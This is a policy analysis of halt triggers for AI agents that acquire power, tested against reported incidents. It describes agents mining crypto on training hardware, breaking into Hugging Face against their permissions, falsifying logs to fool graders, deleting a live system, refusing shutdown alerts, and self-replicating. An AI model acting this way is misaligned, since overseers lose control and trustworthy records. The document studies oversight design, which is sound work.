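| Fixed trigger | Any agent that reaches the stated amount, act or capability, even with permission | Amounts split or kept just below the limit, and dangers that nobody listed | More false halts as ordinary agents reach the limit, or regular renegotiation |
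| Permission-based trigger | Agents that exceed their instructions, even by a small amount | Power that principals grant willingly, and breaches of vague or unlimited permissions | Nearly complete permission records that the developer can't rewrite |
| Norm-indexed trigger | Agents that hold far more than similar agents do | Growth shared by all agents, including growth that developers cause by selling products | Regular surveys of what agents may do, and disputes over which agents to compare |
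| Norm-indexed alert with fixed conditions for a halt | Unusual acquisitions early on, and a few extreme acts later | Suspicious conduct that never meets a fixed condition, and slow growth that never sets off an alert | Monitoring, trained investigators and a rule for inquiries that reach no conclusion |
| Dated baseline | Growth since the agreed date, even if every agent shares it | New kinds of access that the original survey left out | More alerts as practice moves on, and a joint decision for each update |

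## Testing the candidate triggers on incidents and experiments

Real events offer a check on these predictions, as long as the drafter settles the wording of each trigger first. Almost any incident will meet a condition that someone wrote with that incident in mind. The tests below use four conditions, two of them fixed:

- An agent meets the fixed money trigger by controlling more than $1,000.
- It meets the fixed access trigger by having administrator rights on any computer system.
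- It meets the permission-based trigger by gaining money, accounts, credentials, computing power or system access beyond its recorded permission.
- It meets the norm-indexed trigger by holding more than ten times what is usual for comparable agents.

An agent may meet a condition long before anyone has evidence of it, and a halt can't begin until someone does.

### Mining during ROME's training

A team linked to Alibaba trained ROME, a model for coding and other multi-step tasks, partly by reinforcement learning. The model practised in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to isolate its actions from other systems. According to the team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining,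 which uses computing power to earn digital coins.

The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team compared the alert times with its training logs and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted some of the training hardware to cryptocurrency mining, which nobody had asked it to do and its tasks did not require.

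The agent met the permission-based trigger as soon as it began mining, but the team had no evidence of this until it matched the alerts with the logs. The report gives no dates, so the length of the delay is unknown. An inspector would also have had trouble finding a record of what the agent was allowed to do. The team writes that the agent violated an "assumed execution boundary", which suggests that nobody had listed the permitted uses of the hardware. A permission-based trigger therefore needs a rule that agents may do only what their recorded permission covers, because few developers will think to forbid mining.

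The developer could still have argued that the agent acquired no computing power, since it already had access to those chips for training. A drafter could close this gap by covering resources that an agent "gains or diverts".

The fixed triggers would have been less useful. The team does not mention administrator rights or give the value of the coins, which may have been far below $1,000. The result for the norm-indexed trigger depends on what it measures. Ordinary commercial agents hardly ever mine coins, so a threshold of ten times their norm would be close to zero, and any mining would exceed it. But if the trigger measured computing power, ROME would have looked like any other model in training, because it stayed on the hardware it had.

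The team calls the mining an "instrumental side effect" of reinforcement learning, but the incident only weakly supports the theory of instrumental convergence. Omohundro's chess robot would seek money to buy chess books, whereas ROME had no apparent use for the coins and may simply have reproduced something from the code it was trained on. A firewall designed to catch intruders detected the behaviour before anyone watching the training did. Inspectors who received only payment and login records would have missed it.

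### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent had to break into a piece of test software and bring back a short code as proof. The agents had no permission to use the internet or to contact one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, on an improvised message board, and that about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators worked for METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

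The trouble began two months earlier, during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates below, except for the June alert, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew at the time | Trigger first met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking other agents for a file | An internal team saw the message board in use in late May | None, since a note is not a resource |
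| 26 May | One reached the internet without permission | The same team saw forbidden internet access in late May | Permission-based |
| 26 June | Some gained administrator rights on an internal system | A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff let the evaluation continue | Fixed access |
| 10 July | One shared 14 Hugging Face logins that people had left exposed online | OpenAI had not yet noticed | None new |
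| 11 July | Some ran commands on Hugging Face's servers | OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | None new |
| 19 July | Some gained administrator rights in OpenAI's research cloud | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation | None new |

The permission-based trigger would have fired 46 days before the agents ran commands at Hugging Face, based on evidence that OpenAI's staff already had. But the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know what the internal team had seen in May. A trigger would have helped only if staff had been required to report such observations to someone with the power to act on them.

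The trigger might also have fired too often. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment during one of the training runs that produced the main model. Some earned rewards this way, so training may have reinforced the behavior. If every successful probe counted as a breach, inspectors would have received many alarms in May and June, mostly about agents that never attacked anyone. The reports make it easy to pick out the important alarms in hindsight.

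The fixed money trigger would have missed the whole incident, because the agents sought information and access rather than money. A trigger on opening accounts might have missed the attack on Hugging Face. Agents tried to register there, but OpenAI told the investigators that it had not seen any succeed. The agents used other people's logins instead. The fixed access trigger would have fired 15 days before the break-in, but it would also fire for any hobbyist who gives an OpenClaw agent administrator rights.

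The result of the norm-indexed trigger depends on the comparison group. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined the attack. Compared with that group, an agent that attacked Hugging Face was behaving normally. But OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and 700 would be only 3.5% of 20,000. Commercial products would be a poor comparison for agents in a sealed test.

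### Cheating on a test and seeking power

The two accounts differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI says a main cause of the incident was that agents tried to look up solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, since many had already worked out the code they needed. These agents had read that a grader would also check how they got the code, and were looking for a way to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

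Many of the agents also had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

An agent that takes more than its task calls for is seeking power, even if it only wants to cheat on an impossible test, which seems less alarming than wanting to take over. OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. This behavior is closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted than anything in the ROME report. The permission-based trigger would fire whatever the motive, although investigators would want to know the motive before recommending a halt.

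Investigators might not be able to trust the logs. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of what they did. The cases found were small trials in which agents tried to deceive the automated grader, not people. Even these trials could have stopped training under a two-stage design that lists falsified records as a condition for a halt.

However, nobody could have confirmed this quickly. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI in late July and August, used about $400,000 in free computing credits from the company, and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine, and this excluded most of the events in May and June. Investigators working under a treaty would need the right to choose the dates themselves.

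### An outage with nothing acquired

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud business lost a customer-facing system for 13 hours after engineers let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent chose to delete the system's environment and rebuild it. It had the same permissions as the engineer who ran it. Changes like this normally needed a second person's approval, but this one didn't.

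Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of access rights) and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a person typing commands. It says the outage affected one service, a tool that shows customers what they are spending, in one of its 39 regions. It now requires a second person to review access to live systems. Both accounts could be right, because an agent can make a bad decision that it could carry out only because its role was misconfigured.

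The agent gained nothing during the incident, so the fixed money trigger would not have fired. The fixed access trigger might have fired if the engineer's rights were equivalent to an administrator's. But it would have fired when the engineer started the tool, and also for every colleague who did the same.

The result of the permission-based trigger depends on whether inspectors go by the recorded permissions or by what the company intended. The recorded role allowed the deletion, so by the record the agent stayed within its permission. But Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", so the record did not match the company's intention. Going by the intention, inspectors would find that the agent had exceeded its permission because of somebody else's mistake. They should therefore go by the record, and treat a mistaken record as a fault for the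 company to correct.

A norm-indexed trigger would probably not have fired either. Skipping a second approval broke with Amazon's usual practice, but users of other coding agents often skip approvals too.

None of this calls for a halt to frontier training, so it would have been correct for the trigger not to fire. Requiring a second approval was a simpler and more direct remedy. But the trigger also would not have fired if the agent had deleted a hospital's records, because it detects acquisition, not harm. An agreement meant to cover both would need a separate rule for serious accidents.

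### Comparing what an agent takes with what its task needs

Laboratory tests can compare what an agent takes with the minimum that its task requires, a reference point that none of the four triggers has. *SysAdmin*, the test in which an AI judge seldom flagged power-seeking, makes this comparison. Each model acts as the administrator of a Linux computer and works through ten tasks in a row. One task is to create an account that lets an auditor read the system's logs. An agent that also gives itself permanent administrator rights has taken more than it needed. Using extra rights does not count as excess if the task requires them.

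The researchers ran seven models under four conditions. The instructions either threatened the model with termination if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, warned that someone would review its work for shortcuts, did both, or did neither. With ten runs for each combination, this made 2,800 tasks.

| Condition | Tasks flagged as power-seeking |
|---|---|
| Neither addition | 2.00% |
| Threat of termination only | 1.00% |
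| Warning of review only | 2.14% |
| Both | 2.14% |

The threat did not make the models seek more power overall, although too few tasks were flagged to conclude much. Each condition had 700 tasks, so the rates of 2% and 1% represent 14 and 7 flagged tasks.

After a correction for the AI judge's errors, rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for 24 of the 51 flags, often because it finished one task, guessed the instructions for another from its name, and began it before anyone had assigned it. The researchers attributed much of this to hallucination. A halt trigger based on the same test could therefore have fired because of a hallucination.

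The rates may also be too low. The correction assumes that the judge missed nothing in the 2,749 tasks it cleared, but people checked only a sample of them. They found no mistakes in the first 51, which on its own would still be consistent with about 160 missed cases. They then checked more, but the paper does not say how many. The judge also flagged longer tasks more often, at 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20 turns compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. No task could last more than 25 turns, whereas some agents in the Hugging Face incident ran for days.

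The low overall rate also depends on what the researchers chose to count. In some runs, they sent the model a security alert, with a valid code, telling it to abandon its task. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of the alerts. The paper lists resisting shutdown or oversight as a sign of power-seeking, but it scores these refusals separately, as resistance to changing goals. Including them in the main category would have made the result look far worse, although the models had a reason to be suspicious because the alerts arrived as ordinary user messages.

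Measuring what an agent takes against what it needs can catch one that takes too much without exceeding its permissions. *SysAdmin*'s models had administrator permissions from the start, so a trigger based only on access rights would have missed most of what the judge flagged. These agents resemble the nine in the worked example that no longer had to exceed their limits. But researchers can define the minimum needed for ten short tasks far more easily than an inspector can for an office agent whose job is "keeping us supplied".

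### Testing whether models can copy themselves

Early company policies based their replication thresholds on what models could do, so developers needed capability tests. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, which breaks self-replication into the skills it would require, such as obtaining computing power independently. By the third quarter of 2025, models were improving at several of these skills, but only in simplified, controlled settings, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

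Tests of separate skills and tests of the whole process have led to different conclusions about autonomous replication. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, compares RepliBench with a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues that used fewer but more integrated scenarios. It rates autonomous replication "weakly implausible" based on RepliBench and "weakly plausible" based on Pan's study. Neither study showed a model replicating without help while also having to find resources and avoid detection.

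Both studies tested models that are now old. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), agents did replicate themselves in tests, some of them using models small enough for consumer hardware. A frontier model would have a harder time because it would first need to obtain its own weights and might then need specialised machines. The Hugging Face agents obtained credentials and ran programs on other companies' computers, which are among the steps replication would require, but OpenAI's timeline includes no copying of weights.

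Some newer tests examine when a model copies itself as well as whether it can. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes two scenarios. In one, the agent has to keep a service running as demand changes, and starting more copies may be part of the job. In the other, an automated process regularly shuts services down to free up resources. A fixed capability trigger would treat a successful copy the same way in both. Applying a permission-based trigger would require deciding whether the instruction to keep the service running also permitted the copies. Drafters have had the same problem with the replication clause from Beijing.

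We may learn little from a single ability or action. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score models on misaligned motive, capability to do harm and evasion of monitoring, then multiply the three scores. A model that scores 0.5 on each therefore gets a higher result (0.125) than one that scores 0.8 on motive, 0.8 on capability and 0.1 on evasion (0.064). Power-seeking is only one of 13 aspects that go into the result.

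Across 13 models, this total had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the models failed in 400 simulated cases. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. Some correlation was also to be expected, because a case counted as a failure only if the model reached a harmful goal and evaded the monitor, and the total already includes both abilities. Still, combining signs fits the Hugging Face incident, where the agents took access they had not been given and some also falsified their records. A trigger that required both signs would produce fewer false alarms than one that fired when agents only took access, but it would fire later.

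### How common practice enters the laboratory

A laboratory baseline seems to avoid the problem of changing norms. Creating a read-only account for an auditor will require the same access in 2031 as it does now, however many office agents have credit cards by then.

But *SysAdmin* shows how standard practice can affect the baseline a judge uses. Its judges were too strict at first, so the researchers adjusted their instructions. Among other changes, the judges no longer counted unnecessary use of administrator commands as power-seeking if it was standard practice. This was a sensible way to reduce false alarms, and the researchers suggest counting such cases in future as an upper bound. But because part of the baseline is now a deployment norm, a judge with the same instructions could flag less if administrators come to let agents do more without asking.

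The judge will change too. *SysAdmin* used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and Google may one day withdraw that model. A newer model, trained on more recent text in which agents with passwords and budgets are ordinary, may flag less of their behavior. Human reviewers' standards could shift in the same way, as those of Pauly's fisheries scientists did.

Test designers also have to replace their tasks, because models master the old ones or learn to recognise them. The new tasks will probably come from the work agents do at the time. A purchasing task written in 2024 might have had the agent prepare an order for a person to pay, while one written in 2028 might give the agent a wallet. The minimum access for "buying toner" would then include a wallet, even though nobody decided to loosen the test.

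A laboratory baseline mostly postpones the problem until someone revises the test. It is still useful because a revision has a date and an author, and researchers can measure its effect by running the old and new versions on the same model. If the old version flagged 2% of tasks and the new one 0.5%, the change in the test would explain the drop. Researchers can't make this comparison with the deployment norm of 2024 because they can't rerun it.

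### The results side by side

The grid shows the four triggers applied to the three incidents and to the 40 *SysAdmin* tasks in which human reviewers agreed with the judge that a model had sought power.

| Event | Fixed: more than $1,000 | Fixed: administrator rights | Permission-based | Norm-indexed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME's mining (date unpublished) | Unknown, since the team gives no value for the coins | No, on the facts reported | Yes, once the team had matched firewall alerts with training logs | Yes if it measures mining, no if it measures computing power |
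| Hugging Face break-in (July 2026) | No | Yes, on 26 June, with a monitoring alert the next day | Yes, on 26 May, when staff were seeing forbidden internet access | Yes compared with all agents in the evaluation, no compared with those on the message board |
| Amazon outage (December 2025) | No | Possibly, when the engineer started the tool, on the evidence of its access settings | No, on the evidence of the recorded role | Probably not |
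| *SysAdmin*'s 40 confirmed tasks | No | Yes, but also in the other 2,760 tasks | Mostly no, if their administrator rights count as permission | Unclear, since the judge had already excused standard practice |

One case is enough to show that a trigger's wording can fail. The Hugging Face break-in shows that a trigger on money can miss a serious attack, and that a norm-indexed trigger can give opposite results depending on which of two reasonable comparison groups is used.

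The permission-based trigger caught both incidents in which agents took something they did not already have, but with only two cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 100%. Inspectors cannot calculate a false-alarm rate from these incidents, because they would need to know how many agents exceeded their permissions in the same months and did nothing worse. The published accounts do not include that number.

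The sample also leans towards research. ROME was in training and the Hugging Face agents were under evaluation, so their developers set their permissions and commercial norms hardly applied. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models hacked real systems, but those hacks also happened in tests before release. None of these incidents involves an office agent that slowly built up a reserve from an approved budget, the case where deployment norms matter most.

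An agent that gathered resources within its permissions would also be unlikely to appear on a list like this, because it would not have set off a firewall or a security alert, and nobody would have written a report about it. ROME and the Hugging Face agents came to light because they crossed a boundary that somebody was watching, so a trigger based on boundary crossings was bound to do well on them.

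## Revising the reference point without letting developers set it

A dated baseline will eventually need revising, if only because prices rise. The parties should settle in advance who may change it and on what evidence. Otherwise it can go unrevised for decades, like one reporting threshold in American banking that has stayed at the same figure for more than fifty years.

### A cash threshold from 1972

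Banks in the United States must report cash transactions that exceed $10,000 in a day. The Bank Secrecy Act required reports that would be highly useful to investigators but did not name a sum. The Treasury chose $10,000 in a regulation completed in 1972 and has not adjusted it for inflation since. According to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by Congress's audit office (GAO), the equivalent sum in 2023 was about $72,880.

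Inflation made the rule stricter without anyone deciding to tighten it. Banks and other businesses filed 20.9 million reports in fiscal year 2023, 62% more than in 2002. If the threshold had followed inflation, they would have filed at least 90% fewer in every year since 2014. Inflation is probably not the only cause of the growth, since software has also become better than bank tellers at adding up a customer's transactions.

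Of the 167 million reports filed between fiscal years 2014 and 2023, law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% through the portal of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury agency that collects them. The figure is imprecise, because an investigator can read a summary without opening the report, and a single download can mark up to 5,000 reports as opened. Agencies mostly search the reports for the names of people they already suspect, so most reports will never match, and a low rate doesn't make them useless. But GAO's *Money Laundering* (1994) argued that the government could cut the number of reports substantially without harming law enforcement.

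### Splitting deposits

Someone with $18,000 in cash can try to avoid a report by depositing $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. This is called structuring and is a federal crime. Since 1987 banks have had to add together related transactions made on the same day, and they must file a separate suspicious activity report if a customer seems to be splitting deposits on purpose. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023.

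Many law enforcement officials told GAO that the reporting threshold is valuable partly because criminals who avoid one report often behave in ways that lead to another. A halt trigger could work similarly, since a set of wallets that each hold just under the limit would be a reason to ask questions. That pattern alone would not justify a halt, because a company might split its agents' budgets merely to avoid paperwork, just as some bank customers split deposits merely to avoid giving personal details.

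The trigger would have to define which wallets to add together. Banks have found this kind of grouping difficult. Some identify everyone who makes a cash transaction, in case the day's total passes $10,000, while others wait until a single transaction exceeds that amount. One large bank described reports that named more than 750 people or businesses. For agents, the parties could add up all the wallets that serve one principal, and separately add up all the wallets that one company operates, but a large operator's total would pass any useful limit every day.

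### Arguments over a higher threshold

Community banks want the Treasury to raise the threshold to $30,000. Their trade association, ICBA, and its state affiliates argue in *Joint Letter to Treasury Department on Raising SAR and CTR Thresholds* that the old figure captures far more transactions than intended and diverts staff to routine filing. Estimates of the cost differ widely. FinCEN's work out at about $3.40 per report, but several banks and credit unions gave GAO figures between $10 and $81.

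Investigators mostly oppose raising the threshold. In GAO's survey, an estimated 76% of agencies thought a higher threshold would hurt their ability to fight crime, and about half thought a lower one would help them. CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* reports a 98% conviction rate in cases where IRS criminal investigators used filings under the Act. But those filings include suspicious activity reports, so the rate does not measure what the cash reports contributed. GAO found that only about 35 IRS criminal cases a year began with a cash report, although investigators use the reports more often to find leads in cases they have already opened.

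Data on use do not settle the argument either. In 2023 agencies opened a somewhat larger share of the reports for more than $50,000 (3.4%) than of those for less (2.2%). Yet more than half of the reports they opened were for $20,000 or less, because so many reports are for sums that small. Raising the threshold to $20,000 would have removed 65% of filings in 2023, including many that agencies opened.

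### The threshold in late 2026

The threshold is still $10,000. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 30 to 24 in January, according to ICBA (2026), and a Senate bill announced by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) has the same figures. Roland (2026) reports in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML* that FinCEN's director told lawmakers in July that senior Treasury officials were discussing the thresholds, but a related rule proposal had left them unchanged.

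In September the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the department was working on threshold increases that would depend partly on how long a bank had known its customer (PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026)). Meanwhile, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026) lowers the threshold for certain money services businesses along the southwest border, which must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more from 3 September until 1 March 2027.

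The cash rule is a better model for an alert than for a halt, since nobody could stop AI training 20 million times a year. Its most useful lesson is to tie a threshold to an index that the regulated companies cannot raise. The House bill would tie the cash threshold to the Consumer Price Index, which the government's Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes. A deployment norm would not meet this test, because AI developers can raise it by changing their products. A drafter could therefore let a dollar limit for agents rise automatically with consumer prices and require a decision for any larger increase.

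### Clauses that respond to competitors

The closest AI precedents are clauses in company safety frameworks that let requirements change when competitors act. The clause in OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed weaker safeguards, while Anthropic's can require the company to catch up with competitors' stronger safeguards.

A treaty could borrow two of OpenAI's conditions, confirming the facts and announcing the change, so that no one could loosen the rules because of a rumour or without outsiders knowing. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions. Its promise to remain more protective than the rival would also allow it to weaken its safeguards a lot. If one developer's safeguards stop 95% of attacks and a rival's stop 60%, the first could drop to 61% and still keep that promise.

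Another condition, that the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, would have to prevent such a drop. Whether it does depends on the baseline used to measure marginal risk. If the baseline includes the rival's poorly protected model, attackers already have most of what they need, and a second such model seems to add little risk. Compared with a world without either model, both add a lot.

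Alaga and Chen, both METR researchers, call these post-AI and pre-AI baselines. They advise stating which one applies. This matters because two developers using different baselines could publish opposite findings about equally dangerous models and both be right.

Suppose the usual spending limit for an agent was $500 in December 2026 and $1,000 a few years later, and a company now wants to give its agent $1,200. The new limit would be 20% above current practice and 140% above the December 2026 baseline. Compared with the years when agents had no money, the whole $1,200 would be new. A reviewer who sees only the 20% figure will probably approve the request.

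### Five years of 20% increases

The gap between the first two figures can grow quickly even if everyone follows the rules. Suppose an agreement lets companies set spending limits up to 20% above last year's norm. In the table, companies use the full allowance every year, so each year's maximum becomes the next year's norm. The alternative always applies the 20% to the December 2026 norm.

| December | Usual limit under the moving rule | Rise in the past year | Rise since 2026 | Highest limit under the dated baseline |
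|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $500 | – | – | $600 |
| 2027 | $600 | 20% | 20% | $600 |
| 2028 | $720 | 20% | 44% | $600 |
| 2029 | $864 | 20% | 73% | $600 |
| 2030 | $1,037 | 20% | 107% | $600 |
| 2031 | $1,244 | 20% | 149% | $600 |

After *n* years, the usual limit under the moving rule is

$500 × 1.2ⁿ

which is about two and a half times the original after five years. No company has broken the rule, and no annual review has found a rise of more than 20%. Under the dated baseline, a company that wanted a $720 limit in 2028 would have had to ask the other parties for it.

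The interval between reviews matters as much as the percentage. If the parties allowed a 20% increase every six months, the usual limit could reach about $3,100 in five years. Indexing it to consumer prices would bring it to only $580 if inflation averaged 3%.

The moving rule would still catch a company that went from $500 to $2,000 in one year. Companies might also leave part of the allowance unused, but competition gives them a reason to use it, because customers may prefer the agent that interrupts them less often.

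### Measuring the norm again

Suppose the parties adopt the two-stage design and set its alert at $5,000, ten times the usual limit in December 2026. Two years later, some developers ask them to raise it to $8,000.

The parties need a current record of the norm before they can consider the request. An inspectorate they fund jointly could measure the norm once a year by asking each company how many agents held each permission on a particular day and what their limits were. It would name the day only afterwards, so that developers could not adjust their defaults in advance.

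Most of these data would come from the developers whose limits are in question, and even honest companies would have to decide what counts as an agent. If a company has 600 agents that may spend $200 each and 400 that may spend $1,000, the median limit is $200. If it leaves out 300 of the cheaper agents because they have been idle for a month, the median becomes $1,000. The inspectorate should therefore write the definitions itself and check a sample of the answers against payment companies' records. Neither step would reveal much about agents that people run on their own computers.

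A large developer could also move the norm without misreporting anything. The inspectorate could expose this by recalculating the median with each large developer left out in turn. If the norm is $2,000 with one company and $500 without it, voters will know that company's product raised it. They would still have to decide whether to discount that product, since it may be the one most customers prefer.

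The inspectorate should also record how each inquiry ends. GAO found that FinCEN had no performance goals specific to cash reports and did not evaluate the reporting requirements using its data on which reports investigators opened. Only about 13% of law enforcement agencies tracked their own use of the reports. So after five decades, banks and investigators still argue about the threshold without knowing how many convictions depended on it. Inquiry records would give voters better evidence, although an inquiry "closed as harmless" shows only that investigators found nothing.

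### Who votes, and on what evidence

Developers should be able to present evidence but not to vote on their own limits. In a treaty, the states would vote, and raising a limit could require a two-thirds majority. That standard is demanding enough that the bill on cash reports, which the House committee backed by 30 votes to 24 (56%), would have failed. A government with a leading AI company may still vote as that company wishes, and if only two or three states have such companies, a large majority of the states voting may know little about the technology. In an agreement among companies, outside members would need a majority of the votes, and the companies would probably argue over who appoints them.

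Developers who want a higher reference point should have to show that it is safe, not just that many agents already exceed the old one. Voters would need to know at least how many false alarms the change would remove and how many dangerous agents it would miss. The example below uses invented numbers for 10,000 ordinary agents and for a separate experiment on 50 test agents with a hidden goal of gaining resources.

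| Alert level | Ordinary agents that set it off | Test agents that set it off | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 300 (3%) | 40 (80%) | 27 |
| $8,000 | 60 (0.6%) | 25 (50%) | 83 |

The higher level looks three times as good if judged only by the likelihood ratio. It removes 240 false alarms, which would save investigators much work, but it also raises the share of dangerous agents that escape notice from 20% to 50%. Voters might accept this if another safeguard, such as a check on how agents spend the money, caught most of those agents. Otherwise they should probably keep the current level and hire more investigators.

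The inspectorate could not prove from its own records that the band between $5,000 and $8,000 is safe. Even if investigators had examined 240 agents in that band and found all of them harmless, as many as about 1 in 80 could still be dangerous, with 95% confidence. The experiment is also limited because test agents are an imperfect stand-in for real ones.

Developers might propose a concession like Bessent's, with higher limits for agents that have long, clean records. A bank can learn something from a customer's history because the customer remains the same person. But an agent's account may run on a new model after every update, and the old record would then describe a different system. A dangerous agent could also behave well until its limit rose. If the parties allow higher limits at all, each new model should start again at the lowest limit.

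### Missed deadlines and deadlock

The inspectorate could publish the norm every year while the parties vote on increases only every second year, so that small increases have fewer chances to accumulate. Two years is a long time for agent products, so the House bill's five-year interval would be too long for them, though it would suit inflation adjustments.

A treaty that requires reviews of the level should also state what happens if a review is late, because the reviewer may miss the deadline. In a law that took effect in January 2021, Congress ordered the Treasury to review the cash threshold within a year. GAO found that the Treasury had not delivered its findings by July 2024, and the House bill of March 2026 would require the same reviews. In testimony in May 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that statistics on the reports' use, which the law also required,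 were "nowhere to be found".

The safest default is to keep the old level in force if the review is late or the vote fails. A developer that wants a higher level then has a reason to supply its data on time. But the default also gives power to any group of parties large enough to block a change, and the cash threshold shows how long an old figure can remain in force. If the level stayed at $5,000 while more ordinary agents passed it, inquiries would pile up, and overworked investigators might start to close them without looking.

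Temporary exemptions could relieve some of that pressure. The parties might exempt purchasing agents in hospitals for one year, up to a stated amount, with the exemption ending unless they voted to renew it. Its conditions would have to be easy to check. Banks can exempt some business customers from cash reports, but representatives of large banks told GAO that they seldom do so because the exemptions take more time and carry more legal risk than filing the reports. If exemptions are easy, however, the parties may renew them every year out of habit until the exceptions matter more than the level.

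Some disagreements will be about facts, such as whether 300 or 3,000 agents set off the alert. An independent panel could settle those within a fixed time, although it would mostly rely on the same company data. The parties themselves would have to decide how many missed agents are acceptable in exchange for fewer inquiries.

### Lowering the level again

Lowering the reference point should be easier than raising it, because a mistaken cut mainly wastes investigators' time. The parties could approve a cut by simple majority. After a serious incident, the inspectorate could also lower the reference point on its own for one class of agent for six months.

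FinCEN's border order is an example of a limited cut. It specifies a region, a type of business and an end date, and Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) notes that the latest version covers less territory than the one before. A temporary cut can therefore be narrowed as well as made permanent, but it may meet immediate resistance. In March 2025 FinCEN tried a border limit of $200, which was met with a court restraining order, and the replacement order set the limit at $1,000 (ABA Banking Journal (2025)).

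Permanent cuts seem harder still. In November 2026 FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old proposal to lower a different threshold, for information on cross-border transfers (Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*). The proposal would have cut that threshold from $3,000 to $250 for some transfers (EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*). Developers who had built products around an $8,000 alert would probably fight a return to $5,000 in much the same way. The parties could make such a fight less likely by letting every rise expire after four years unless they renewed it, so that a return to the old level would not need a new majority.

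Suddenly lowering the alert threshold would also flag agents that had done nothing new. If it fell from $8,000 to $5,000, every agent with an approved $7,000 would trigger an alert. Sixty days' notice would let companies reduce those budgets, but it would also give an agent with a hidden purpose time to move its money. Inspectors could instead lower the threshold without notice and make one list of the agents already above it. They would then check the largest balances first, without treating everything on the list as newly acquired.
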